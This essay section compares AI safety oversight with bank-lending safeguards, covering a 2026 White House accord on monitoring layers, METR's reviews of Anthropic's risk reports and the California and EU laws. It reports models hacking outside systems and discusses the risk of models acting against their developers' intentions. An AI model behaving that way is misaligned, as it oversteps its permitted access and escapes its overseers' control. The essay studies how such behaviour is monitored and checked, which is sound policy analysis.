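A lender always notices a missed payment, but outsiders may never learn that an AI developer has broken a safety promise. The developer's expected loss from a breach therefore depends on how likely outsiders are to discover it. The developer in the earlier example would keep promises costing up to $90 billion if discovery were certain. If the chance of discovery is one in three, the limit falls to $30 billion. An auditor who doubles that chance raises the limit to $60 billion.

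Six companies have agreed to hire such auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers. First, internal controls monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from breaking into outside systems. Second, an internal team checks the controls. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

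The accord set no dates, but the White House published some in December, listing SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

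All of this is monitoring. The accord adds no sanction, so a company that missed the deadline might displease the White House, but nobody could fine it. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation.

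An internal team may also find a problem but be unable to act on it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee could help if it hears such warnings directly and has directors willing to overrule the executives. The auditor would be more useful to outsiders, but only if it may publish its findings or take them to someone with power over the company. Neither the four layers nor the December deadlines settle this.

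The auditor also has less effect as the developer's alternatives improve. Once the developer in the example would lose only $18 billion by losing trust, even an auditor who catches every breach can enforce only promises that cost less than $18 billion to keep.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has already let an outside evaluator review its risk reports. In a review dated May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

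METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October and covered the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, which gives little reassurance about the next models.

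METR had much better access for its November work on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

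That access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but added that it was plausible the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But it finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

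Readers of METR's work can't check most of it either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because details of how AI speeds up research would help rivals do the same and so could bring on the danger that the review was meant to measure. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

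Banks handle secrets in a similar way. One bank examines a company's accounts for all its depositors, which is cheaper than having every investor do so, as *Financial Intermediation* (1996) explains, and the public needn't see the accounts. But a bank that judges badly loses money, while an evaluator like METR mainly risks its reputation. Reputation can be a real incentive. *Reputation, Renegotiation, and the Choice between Bank Loans and Publicly Traded Debt* (Chemmanur and Fulghieri, 1994) models a bank that judges troubled borrowers more carefully because it wants to be known for making the right decision. The incentive is weaker if nobody can find out whether the judgment was right, and heavy redaction makes it harder to find out. If AI does more of the research, more of the evidence about risk will also be a trade secret, so the public may see less as the stakes rise.

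In September, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) criticizes this promise in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a building with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

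Gyges is right that the most important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic would be most tempted to do that when it had something to hide. But if METR is free to announce that it has lost access, ending it would itself be a warning. The arrangement would then work like a covenant, though it would rely on customers and governments to react. METR also doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, since it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon too. But all of these companies have given METR access and free use of their models, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it judges.

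A covenant also needs a fixed trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy since the previous report. The new threshold may well be better, but a bank wouldn't let a borrower change a threshold in the same document that reports whether she has crossed it.

### What the law can add

Only a law can impose a sanction that a developer can't waive. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. This turns a voluntary promise into one that the attorney general can enforce in court. A developer may rewrite its framework, but it has to publish the new version and justify any material change. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation,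 which would hardly affect a company's decision to keep a promise when billions of dollars are at stake.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and examine a model itself, and a developer that refuses this monitoring risks a fine. From August 2026, the Act as adopted allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Anthropic's annualised revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025, the maximum would be about $270 million.

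That fine grows with revenue, but it is only 1.5 percent of the $18 billion in trust the hypothetical developer has left to lose after its outside option improves. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. Losing European sales could cost far more than the fine, and that loss grows as the model becomes more valuable. But the Act mainly applies to models offered in Europe, so it puts less pressure on a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research.

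| Arrangement | Safeguard it resembles | What it changes in the repayment condition | Who enforces it | Does its force grow with the stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord: internal team and board committee | Monitoring | The chance that directors learn of a breach | The company | No |
| Accord: outside auditor | Monitoring | The chance that a breach comes out, if the auditor can report it | The company that hires the auditor | No |
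| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Monitoring | The chance that a breach comes out | METR, while Anthropic grants access | No, and redactions may increase |
| California's law | Sanction | The sanction, by up to $1 million per violation | The state's attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act | Monitoring, covenant and sanction | The chance that a breach comes out, and the sanction | The European Commission | Partly, with revenue and European sales |

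None of these arrangements works like collateral. There is also no general cross-default clause, since a company that breaks the White House accord owes nothing extra in California or Brussels. A large deposit that a developer forfeits if it breaks a specified promise would be closer to collateral. The deposit would have to grow with each new model, or it would soon be too small to matter.

Laws can also weaken. Mowshowitz found a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill stronger in some ways than the bill it was based on and weaker in others, and thought it would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Sanctions protect the public only while they remain in force, and developers with more at stake have more reason to lobby against them.

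### Delays and rules made too early

The direct cost of monitoring is small for companies of this size. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, plus the time of the employees who helped. Delay could cost much more. An eleven-week wait for a similar review of every new model would be almost twice as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. A developer would object less if its rivals had to wait as well, which is an argument for applying the requirement to all developers. Smaller developers might still struggle, because an audit can cost them nearly as much as it costs a large company.

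A bigger worry is that lawmakers may set fixed rules before anyone understands the risks. The California and European laws both use the amount of computation used to train a model to help decide which developers face the strictest duties. Computation is easy to measure, but a developer may find ways to make a model more dangerous without using more of it. Measuring the danger directly is harder. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at twice the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. If a law required a pause at exactly twice the earlier rate, the developer and the regulator could both find respectable evidence for their side.

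Lenders also write covenants before they know what will go wrong, and they often waive them later. The borrower has to ask for a waiver, and the bank can refuse or demand something in return, such as a smaller loan or more collateral. A safety rule could similarly set a strict threshold and let a regulator grant exceptions, as long as it publishes its reasons. A developer with a good argument for changing its promise would have to persuade someone who doesn't profit from the change. The regulator would need staff who understand the evidence well enough to refuse a request, and the companies it regulates would be trying to hire the same people.
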